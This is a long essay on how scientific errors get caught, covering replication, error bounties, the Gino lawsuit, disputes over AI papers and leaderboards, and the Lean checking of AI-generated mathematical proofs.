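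Two of these results bear on whether checking is a skill worth paying for. Teams with more coding experience found the papers they examined less robust. The Institute for Replication thinks these teams were better at spotting weak results, although most teams chose their own papers and this part of the study was exploratory. SCORE also asked people to predict which findings would replicate, and the two groups of forecasters were right 76% and 78% of the time on their best measures. None of the three automated methods predicted replication consistently well. Researchers can apparently often tell which findings are shaky when asked directly.

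### Software and volunteers

A program called statcheck can find some errors in a paper without the study's data. Psychologists usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (roughly, the amount of independent information behind it) and a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. The first two determine the third, so statcheck reads all three from the article and recalculates the p-value. Suppose a paper reports a *t* statistic of 1.80 with 28 degrees of freedom and *p* = 0.04. The usual two-sided test gives 0.08, which is not significant at the customary 0.05 level. But 0.04 would be correct for a one-sided test, so someone has to read the paper to determine whether the reported p-value is wrong.

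Nuijten and colleagues (2016), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology*, used a tool called statcheck to check 16,695 articles published between 1985 and 2013. About half contained at least one p-value that didn't match the test statistic reported with it, and in about one in eight, a mismatch changed whether a result counted as significant. Economists report results in a different format and have their own tool, DORIS. *Statistical reporting errors in economics* (2024) suggests that serious errors are less common where journals require authors to share data and code. Neither tool can detect a badly designed experiment or correctly analysed fake data.

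Volunteers find problems that such programs miss. The microbiologist Elisabeth Bik checked the images in 20,621 biomedical papers by eye, and in 2016 she and two colleagues reported that 3.8% had figures with suspicious duplications. However, journals may do very little about such warnings. In 2019, researchers told journals about serious concerns over 172 clinical trials. More than five years later, journals had retracted 22 of them, or 13%, according to the researchers' BMJ article, as summarized by ERROR (2025), the project that pays people to find mistakes. Some of the other trials may be sound, but clinical guidelines and evidence reviews continue to cite them.

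### A bounty for mistakes

The psychologist Malte Elson thinks science relies too much on luck to find its errors. His example, in Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, is a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff that European governments used to justify cutting their debts. Three years later Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student, tried to reproduce it for a class assignment and found that a key calculation had left out five of the 20 countries it should have included. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the mistake but stood by their overall conclusion.

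In February 2024 Elson and two colleagues started ERROR, a project modelled on the "bug bounties" that software companies pay people for reporting security flaws. The team picks highly cited papers, at first in psychology, and asks the authors for permission and for their data and code. It then pays a reviewer up to 1,000 Swiss francs to check the code, statistics and citations, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs depending on how serious the errors are. Authors receive 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. The University of Bern gave the project 250,000 francs for 100 reviews over four years.

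The first reviewer, Russell Poldrack of Stanford, examined a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel of the University of Iowa. Poldrack checked a tenth of the studies Wessel had surveyed and found some wrongly copied values, a coding mistake in one figure and a few overlooked papers. None of these errors affected the results. Wessel then had his trainees recheck every study, and they found more mistakes but also made some new ones. He said in The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* that this review left him feeling much more exposed than ordinary peer review does.

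By July 2025 ERROR had published four reviews, when an even pace would have required about 35. Elson gives the figure in Gelman (2025), *The ERROR project*, a post on statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. One of the four reviews found an error that undermined a core conclusion of a 2018 paper on racial bias and police killings. ERROR recommended a correction, and other researchers held the authors up as a model for how well they took it. We can learn almost nothing about how common such errors are from four papers, especially since all the authors had volunteered.

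Six months after ERROR launched, authors had agreed to checks of only 17 of the 134 papers selected. Most authors never replied, and some no longer had the data or said they couldn't legally share them. In April 2026, the journal *Science* reported that ERROR also could not find enough reviewers and would offer them publication in a journal as well as money.

Some readers of Gelman's blog were suspicious of the scheme. One asked what would stop an author from planting a mistake and splitting the bounty with a friend. Elson replied that the author would have to wait for the paper to become influential, for only a few thousand francs. The same reader asked why error checking shouldn't be part of every scientist's job. Ruben Arslan, another of ERROR's founders, said he would rather error checking remained a separate institution. He compared it to the American drug regulator, which kept thalidomide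 off the market while German doctors were giving the drug to pregnant women.

ERROR is only indirect evidence about an institution like that, because a bounty is a single payment for extra work, whereas Romero's specialists would check results for a living. The offer of a journal publication suggests that the missing incentive was career credit more than money, which fits Romero's argument. But we can't infer how many people would take a salaried job from a shortage of people willing to do occasional piecework. A salaried critic would also need authors' data, and would have no more success than ERROR in getting it unless journals or funders made sharing compulsory.

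### What critics risk

According to the University of Bern's *ERROR* page, people who look for errors have "little to gain and much to lose". Many suitable reviewers are doctoral students or junior researchers, who may one day need a job or a reference from the people they criticise, and who could also end up in court over their criticism.

Data Colada is a blog by three professors of behavioural science, Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons. In 2021 they told Harvard they had found evidence of fraud in four papers co-authored by Francesca Gino, a professor at its business school who studied dishonesty. Harvard investigated and put her on leave, and in 2023 the bloggers published their evidence. Gino denied the allegations, and that August she sued Harvard and the three bloggers for $25 million, alleging defamation among other things, as Shin (2023) reported in *Dishonesty expert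 accused of fraud sues Harvard and watchdog site*.

In September 2024 Judge Myong Joun dismissed every claim against the bloggers. The Harvard Crimson called this a win for academics who had feared that the suit would discourage others from exposing misconduct. The judge treated the bloggers' conclusions largely as opinions about evidence they had shown their readers, and American law strongly protects such opinions. But the dismissal had taken a year, and supporters had raised more than $378,000 for the defence. In July 2025 the court decided that Gino did not have to pay the bloggers' legal expenses, according to *Francesca Gino Wins A Round In Her Continuing Courtroom Drama* (Byrne, 2025).

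Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025. In November 2026, the judge dismissed her eight remaining claims against the university without deciding whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). Gino has since asked him to reconsider one claim, and Harvard's defamation claim against her is still pending (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

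Despite the suit, Data Colada alleged fraud in a fifth paper eight days after the November ruling. The paper, from 2011, described a study in which teams folded T-shirts under different kinds of leader. *Data Falsificada #5* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2026) compared the data behind the published result with an earlier file from a research assistant and found different T-shirt counts for 29 of 159 participants. Gino's co-author Adam Grant had approached them for help and supplied both files. Still, the three bloggers are well-known professors whose colleagues were ready to pay for lawyers. A doctoral student who saw what the case put them through might reasonably decide to keep quiet.

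Researchers whose work is criticized in public complain that the criticism can turn into harassment. In 2016 the psychologist Susan Fiske, a former president of the Association for Psychological Science, wrote in a draft column about "methodological terrorism" by self-appointed critics on social media. She thought they attacked people's careers and integrity with no editor to restrain them, and that some of their targets had left the field. The same year a researcher posted automated statcheck reports on about 50,000 papers to a public website, including papers in which the program found no errors. The German Psychological Society objected that this could damage reputations, partly because statcheck sometimes flags correct results.

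Gelman replied to Fiske that critics had needed social media to get errors in published work noticed, and that a paper shouldn't be treated as true just because it passed peer review. He is right that public claims can be answered publicly, but this doesn't excuse abusing the person who made them. A critic can reduce the harm by showing her evidence and letting the researchers she is criticizing respond before she publishes, as Data Colada usually does. Poldrack has members of his lab present their own mistakes to the group without blame.

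ERROR examines a paper only if its authors agree. This means its reviews can't fairly be called harassment, but an author who had invented data would be very unlikely to agree.

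## What has outside criticism changed in AI research?

An AI researcher who finds a serious mistake in a published paper usually has nowhere official to report it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how little an AI conference can do about a paper after accepting it. Journal editors can print a correction or retract an article, but the largest AI conferences have no such editors, no procedure for attaching a correction, and no way to make authors withdraw a paper. ICLR lets people comment publicly on submissions, but few people read the comments and they have little influence.

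In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt wrote that authors in the field often passed off speculation as explanation and used mathematics to impress. They also found that authors credited new designs with gains that came from tuning the settings more carefully.

### A track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to open a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where papers that challenge published work would get the same scrutiny and prestige as other papers. The track would be the kind of public venue that Longino thought criticism needs.

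Some of their examples are papers that won awards, including one at ICML in 2022. That paper claimed that condensing a training set into a much smaller artificial one protects the privacy of the people in the original data. Nicholas Carlini and two colleagues replied that the method was no more private than a naive alternative, and that one of the proofs assumed something stronger than its conclusion.

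Other problems are public but hard to find. Researchers have cited Doc2Vec, a method for turning documents into lists of numbers, nearly 14,000 times. Its second author has said publicly that his co-author's results were not reproducible, but a newcomer would have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet. Another researcher pointed out on Twitter that a new training algorithm had beaten a badly tuned rival, but he never wrote a paper about it because he thought the field wouldn't value one.

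Some critics question whether a paper's assumptions are realistic, without alleging a mistake. In 2024 a paper in *Nature* reported that AI models deteriorate quickly if each generation is trained on the previous one's output. Critics kept real data in the training mix and found little or no deterioration. Both results can be correct because they rest on different assumptions. Disputes like this are why Schaeffer and colleagues don't want to limit the track to reproducibility. Several of these critics also wrote the position paper, which concedes that each of its anecdotes probably has two sides.

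Reviewers on the new track would ask whether a critique is rigorous, whether it addresses the main claims of the paper it criticises, and how influential that paper has been. They would reject nitpicking and personal attacks. They would also check that the original authors knew of the objections and had a chance to respond, and would give them a special role in the review. The conference would then link the critique to the original paper. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot, and cite NeurIPS's datasets and benchmarks track as a precedent for creating a separate track for neglected work.

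One objection to the new track is that good critiques already get published. A 2021 paper on deep reinforcement learning found that many supposed advances were not improvements, and it won an award at NeurIPS. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that such papers are harder to get through review, and that this one came after the field had already wasted years. Another worry is that critics make mistakes. One team declared that a defence against attacks on image classifiers was ineffective, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that critiques need strict review, perhaps in several rounds. But they also say that conferences have too few qualified reviewers, and they don't explain where the new track would find them.

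NeurIPS accepted Schaeffer and colleagues' proposal as a paper in 2025, but no major conference appears to have created the track it called for. The closest equivalent is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 and becomes an official track at the NeurIPS meeting of December 2026. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the organisers value failures to reproduce a result as highly as confirmations. Authors must first have their paper accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* states that the papers will not appear in the conference proceedings. The challenge may still not suit critics who can reproduce a result but think it is misleading.

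### A sample critique

*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined one of the highest-scoring papers at ICLR 2025, which introduced a sampler called min-p. A language model gives every possible next fragment of text a probability, and a sampler is the procedure that picks one. Min-p ignores any fragment whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely fragment's. If the fraction is 0.1 and the most likely fragment has a probability of 50%, min-p ignores everything under 5%. Its inventors reported that it produced better and more varied text than older samplers, and that it was already used by software projects with a combined 1.1 million "stars", the approval marks on the code-sharing site GitHub.

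The critics found that the inventors had also asked people to score a second older sampler, but had left out those scores, a third of the total, without explanation. The inventors had claimed an advantage in every setting, but had pooled all their conditions into a single statistical test. When the critics ran 12 separate tests on the same data, min-p was significantly better in five at the usual 0.05 level, and in only one after a standard correction for running so many tests. The inventors had therefore not established their claim. Min-p's average score was still higher in all 12 comparisons, so the critics had not shown that it has no advantage with human judges.

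The critics' evidence on school mathematics problems is stronger. They gave each sampler an equal number of settings to try, using about 6,000 hours of processor time, and min-p's advantage largely disappeared. The inventors objected that the critics had used the wrong prompt format for most of the models. The critics repeated the tests with the right format, and min-p came out ahead on two of 12 models.

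The figure of 1.1 million stars came from searching GitHub for the text "min-p", which also turns up unrelated code. Min-p's inventors withdrew the figure, restored the missing scores and ran a new study with human judges, but they kept their main conclusions. Schaeffer (2026) reports in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy* that three of the four reviewers cited the adoption figures as a reason for their high scores. When he contacted the conference's chairs, they told him to post a comment.

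Schaeffer also writes that conferences have repeatedly rejected the critique, and that ICML sent it for an ethics review in 2026 because it might contain "insinuations of misconduct". This is only his account. He calls the adoption figures "fabricated", but he also says they came from an overly broad search, so the reviewers may have had some reason to worry about his tone. Andreas Kirsch, one of min-p's inventors, also appears in the position paper as a critic who had to fight indifferent reviewers to publish a reproducibility study.

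Other researchers had meanwhile used min-p in a prize-winning NeurIPS 2025 paper to try to make models' answers less alike. Most of the answers remained very similar, and they concluded that the problem had to be fixed in training. If min-p doesn't increase variety, we can learn little from their experiment about samplers that do.

### Publishing only the best score

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators convert the votes into scores. A model that leads another by *d* points should win a share of

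1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

of their contests, so a lead of 10 points means winning about 51% and a lead of 100 points about 64%. AI companies advertise their places on the resulting leaderboard, and journalists report them.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could privately test many variants of a model on a leaderboard and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4. The lead authors work at Cohere, a smaller developer whose models compete on the same leaderboard, and they began the study because one of their models seemed to get too few votes.

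Even if all the variants are equally good, the best score will be too high, because luck makes some variants look better than they are. If luck alone spreads their scores in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected inflation is 10 times the average maximum of a set of standard normal draws, one for each variant.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected inflation of the best score |
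|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

The inflation grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the scores, and most of the argument has been about how large that deviation is. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, which implies a standard deviation of about 27. Arena replied that they had chosen their standard deviation arbitrarily, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of about 5. Singh and colleagues originally claimed a gain of 100 points from 10 variants. They have since lowered that figure in their text, but a summary box in the revised version still gives the old one.

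Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, or a standard deviation of about 10. Arena replied that the two margins overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't rebut the critics, because a developer who can hide the lower score benefits from this noise.

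Arena's better argument is that new votes after a model's release reduce the effect of luck. If a score is 12 points too high after 1,000 votes, another 3,000 fair votes will cut the error to about 3 points. But newspapers cover a model when it comes out, before most of those votes are cast. Arena also says that private testing helps companies find their best model, which is what a benchmark should do. When the variants really differ, part of the gain is real, at least in the sense that the site's voters prefer the winner.

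Arena's voters may prefer a model for reasons that don't matter elsewhere. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that this benchmark has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the live site. If the benefit does carry over, big companies gain most, because Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data.

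Arena denied favouring anyone. It pointed to a testing policy published in March 2024 and said that any company could test as many variants as the site had room for. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and suspected that only some developers knew about the option. Arena promised to state the policy more clearly, to mark retired models, and to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in if the company had tested more than 10 models at once. It did not agree to publish every tested variant's score, which was the critics' main demand. Testing exactly 10 variants would not trigger the label, but by the calculation above it could still raise a company's score by 15 points.

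*The Leaderboard Illusion* passed peer review and appeared at NeurIPS in 2025. Its abstract still includes the finding that one company tested 27 variants, but no longer names Meta.

### Google's chip designer

In June 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a program could arrange the large blocks of a computer chip, such as its memory, in under six hours and at least as well as human engineers. The program learned by trial and error, placing one block at a time and getting a score for the finished layout. Google has since used the method, now called AlphaChip, on several of its chips.

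Engineers had automated this job before with simulated annealing. This old technique makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements, but sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. In 2022 a team inside Google that included Satrajit Chatterjee wrote that well-implemented annealing beat the new program. Google declined to publish the study and dismissed Chatterjee, who sued.

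The best-known outside test came from Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, who had welcomed the result in a commentary that *Nature* printed with the paper. When he and his colleagues tried to reproduce the work, Google had released part of the code, but outsiders couldn't read two key components, so the group had to work out what these did and rewrite them. In the group's 2023 tests, the program did no better than older methods. According to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023), *Nature* attached a warning to the Google paper that September and withdrew Kahng's commentary, while Google said it had vetted the paper thoroughly and stood by it.

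Anna Goldie, one of the paper's lead authors, and her colleagues replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the test had been unfair. They said the San Diego group had not trained the program on other chips beforehand, gave it too little computing power, stopped its training too early and tested it on outdated kinds of chip.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) answered these objections in the latest version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, from late 2025. They used the pre-trained program that Google released in 2024, and also pre-trained one themselves. They ran about ten times as many data-collecting processes as before, trained twice as much as Google's instructions suggest, and added designs for a modern manufacturing process. Annealing and human engineers still did better, with much less computing. The researchers also noticed that Google's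 instructions from 2022 described results without pre-training as comparable to the published ones or better, which weakens the complaint that they had left out pre-training. They say they still can't confirm how well the method works on larger designs, or what Google's own pre-training adds.

Critics can have conflicts of interest too. Igor Markov wrote in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that Google had withheld critical steps and most of the inputs needed to reproduce its results. But Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* points out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells rival design software. Goldie and her colleagues complain that he didn't disclose his part in writing one of the studies he reviewed, and the publisher of Markov's article has opened an investigation into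 its content and disclosures.

In September 2024, *Nature* removed its warning and published an addendum in which the authors gave more detail about their method. Google says the journal's inquiry found entirely in its favour. The San Diego results still give good reason to doubt that the method generally beats older ones. Google's use of AlphaChip shows it can help produce working chips, but a worse tool might do that too. The company could settle much of the dispute by publishing a comparison on designs that anyone can test. When *Communications of the ACM* covered the dispute, experts had been asking for one for more than three years, and Google had not supplied it.

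### New materials

In November 2023 *Nature* published two papers on using AI to find inorganic materials. One described GNoME, a Google DeepMind program that had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and classified almost 400,000 of them as stable, meaning that no mixture of known materials with the same composition would have lower energy. In the other, researchers at Berkeley reported that a robotic laboratory called the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days.

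In 2024, two chemists in California responded to DeepMind's GNoME predictions, saying they had found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Calculating a compound's energy doesn't show whether anyone can make it or would want to. DeepMind could cite 736 of its predicted structures that other laboratories had made independently. This suggests that many of the predictions are physically sound, but chemists needed GNoME least for these materials because they had made them without it.

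The claims about the A-Lab were easier to check because its robots had made physical samples. The laboratory identified its products by X-ray diffraction, in which a powder scatters X-rays into a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged. A program then matched each pattern to a predicted structure. Chemists at Princeton and University College London examined the patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought many products were known compounds in which two metals share the same positions at random. The prediction software modeled only ordered versions, with each metal in its own positions, and so classified them as new.

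In 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published *Author Correction*, a correction to their A-Lab paper. They wrote that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction software, not necessarily to science. They rechecked the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the compounds, but found the evidence for four inconclusive. They dropped one more because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. Reviewers checked the new analysis for *Nature*. The number of successes fell only from 41 to 36, but the team no longer claims that the materials are new to science, which was why most readers had cared about the paper.

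Microsoft demonstrated its program MatterGen by having it design a compound that was supposed to be new. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) found the compound in MatterGen's training data and warned that such programs still mistake known disordered materials for new ordered ones.

### Test answers in the training data

Researchers have long known about a related problem called data leakage, in which information from the test reaches a model during training. Suppose 30% of the patients in a medical test set also appear in the training set. A model that has memorised those patients and gets 70% of the others right will score 79% on the test, but doctors who use it on new patients can expect it to be right only about 70% of the time.

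In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton compiled reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. They also reran studies that predicted civil wars. Several political scientists had reported that complex machine-learning models did this far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in every paper that claimed a large advantage for the complex models. One team, for example, had estimated missing values from the training and test records together, so the test data influenced the training. After Kapoor and Narayanan fixed the leakage, the complex models did little better than logistic regression.

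They could do this because the political scientists had shared their data and code. To prevent such errors, the critics proposed that authors fill in a form explaining why each of eight kinds of leakage can't have affected their results.

### How the disputes ended

| Dispute | What changed | How long it took | What the critics worked from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-p | Authors restored missing scores and withdrew adoption figures, but kept their conclusions | Months | Public data and code, and 6,000 hours of processor time |
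| Chatbot Arena | Operators promised clearer rules and some warning labels, but not to publish every score | About half a year after Cohere first complained | Public votes, data collected from the site, and Cohere's own records |
| Google's chip designer | Authors added details and released a pre-trained program, but kept their claims | Three years to the addendum, and the dispute continues | Incomplete code, rebuilt components and licensed commercial software |
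| A-Lab | Authors gave up the claim of novelty and five of 41 successes | Over two years | Published X-ray patterns and knowledge of existing compounds |

These disputes are famous, so we can't infer from them how often AI researchers correct their mistakes. But in these cases, the researchers conceded most when critics could examine the original data. The data could quickly settle whether a third of the scores was missing, or whether a compound had been in the training data. In the chip dispute, Google did not release its designs, so the two sides spent years arguing about whether the critics' substitute was a fair test.

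The two *Nature* cases are also a reason not to expect too much from giving conferences the powers of a journal. *Nature*'s editors could investigate and print corrections, and they still took more than two years in one case and three in the other. The min-p paper was revised within months, although no one could compel this, but the revisions were only in places where its authors had little to lose.

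The critics in all four disputes worked at leading universities or for a rival company, and most of them needed expensive computing or years of specialist experience. Someone who criticized AI research for a living would need a research budget as well as a salary.

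## Who checks research that AI systems produce?

The disputes over min-p, Chatbot Arena and Google's chip-design system took months or years, and each concerned one paper or one website. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers at once, with results produced by one of its unreleased models. A referee who spent a working week on each paper would need about 15 years to review them all. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

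### The October release

The papers cover 372 open problems. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9% of them. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%.

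A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reported in an outside review, *On mass-produced math* (2026), that 14 other papers had needed repairs, which they consider normal for new mathematics. That makes 17 of the 722 papers with known errors, or 2.4%, but the true share is probably higher because few people can have read more than a handful by then.

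Mistakes can also spread within the release because some of the papers build on others. One paper answers Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, which asks whether some algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the release.

In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had acknowledged that research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Nobody could organise expert review of 722 papers in a few days, but OpenAI also published proofs that a computer can check for many of them.

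### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics and, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), the most popular of its kind among mathematicians. An author writes definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. An author can leave a gap by typing a placeholder, or can assume a claim as an axiom instead of proving it, but Lean can list every placeholder and axiom that a proof uses. If that list contains only the standard axioms and the kernel works properly, the statement follows from those axioms, regardless of who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it.

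Mathematicians can't personally verify everything they build on, so they tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a trust bottleneck and argues that the proof assistant Lean removes it. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 160-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are spaced, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six proof-checking programs accepted the proof and that no human had read it.

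A kernel can have bugs, and Lean's kernel had one in 2026 that threatened this guarantee. Kernels written by different people are unlikely to all have the same bug, so it helps to run several. Someone also has to be able to run the code, and an outside checker may need the developer's help to do that. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, describes how Anthropic asked him to look at its 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem. His computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

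### What Lean leaves to people

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a version in Lean that covers all "natural numbers" instead. This version is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. An AI system asked to settle it could disprove it in a line or two. Lean would accept the disproof because the reasoning would be correct, even though Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

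A mathematician who knows Lean can catch that slip in seconds. Others are much harder to catch, because Lean's main library, Mathlib, lacks many of the definitions that advanced mathematics needs. Just stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently takes over 10,000 extra lines. The company Axiom Math recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked all these definitions. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system could prove it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. This is decent evidence, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

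Some important statements are short. In the October release, the model proved that a large region contains no zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a big step towards the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues point out that the Lean statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. An expert can read the statement quickly, although the paper has 199 pages.

About 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, but the code doesn't always cover the main result. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. In mid-November, Buzzard had no reason to expect the other code to fail, but nobody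 had yet tested it systematically.

AI systems can now write Lean quickly, and some enthusiasts want to translate all of mathematics into it as soon as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support the goal but warn that a badly run effort would be more likely to do lasting damage than merely waste resources. One danger is that later proofs would rest on definitions nobody had read.

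Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found solutions already in the literature, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts. The mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to Erdős problems, and 14 of them were in earlier papers, according to Novaknown. Nor does Lean check whether a paper follows academic norms. In August 2026, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported complaints that OpenAI had broken those norms in its mathematics papers. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the usual standards and would make small updates.

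Journals still assess novelty and credit. Axiom has had people write articles around its Lean-checked proofs, and five leading journals have accepted them, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). This division of labour seems sensible, because referees who don't have to check the logic can spend their time judging whether the theorem is worth having. But this process is too slow to handle 722 papers at once.

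Outsiders can check OpenAI's proofs without access to the model, but they can't check the company's account of how the model found them. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten proofs, so anyone assessing how good the model is at mathematics has to trust the company for much of the answer.

### Two quick confirmations

*5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026) reported that on December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper in which Claude solved the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space must map some smaller closed subspace, other than the one containing only zero, into itself. A Hilbert space is an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space with lengths and angles, and a bounded linear operator is roughly a well-behaved rule for moving all its points. Claude constructed an operator that maps no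 such subspace into itself.

*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), by Go Check Yourself, a website that checks such results, began by unpacking every definition in Claude's Lean statement. This confirmed that the theorem is about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians had found counterexamples for the broader class of Banach spaces in the 1980s, so if the statement had been about Banach spaces, Claude's result would not have been new. The site then rebuilt the proof from its source files and ran it through three kernels, which accepted it with no gaps and only Lean's three standard axioms. It also tested a false version of the theorem, made by removing the condition that the subspace be closed, and the proof failed.

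All of this took about four days. The proof also settled a disagreement, because two preprints from 2023 had claimed that every such operator on a Hilbert space does have an invariant subspace. Meanwhile, the mathematician Cătălin Badea wrote a step-by-step explanation of the construction for human readers. People can study this proof as well as trust it, which nobody can yet do with the 17.4 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis.

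The other confirmation needed no proof checker. In 2000 the American standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, which computers use to create digital signatures. Each curve came from a seed, a 160-bit number that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explanation, and some people suspected a backdoor. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best available story, which was that an NSA employee had made the seeds from a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise. Claude found that the seeds actually came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock.

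The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier. He wrote his own program to test Claude's (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda, 2026). If the generator starts from 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, the 1,842nd number it produces is the seed of the most widely used curve. Even with 10,000 tries from each of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, the chance of hitting a particular 160-bit number by accident is less than 1 in 10<sup>36</sup>.

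The procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda could not explain why. He allowed for this when he calculated how much choice the NSA could have had, which came to barely 30 bits, or about a billion options. The attack that critics had proposed would have needed 70 bits. Valsorda wanted to restore confidence in these curves, but this hardly matters because anyone can run the program.

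### Invented references

Checking an experiment is harder than checking either of those results. No program can read a paper and tell whether the laboratory took the measurements or picked suitable participants, and repeating the experiment may cost as much as doing it the first time. AI can speed up the writing without speeding up the experiment. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking. The survey relies on scientists' own impressions, but an AI company would have little reason to make up the backlog result.

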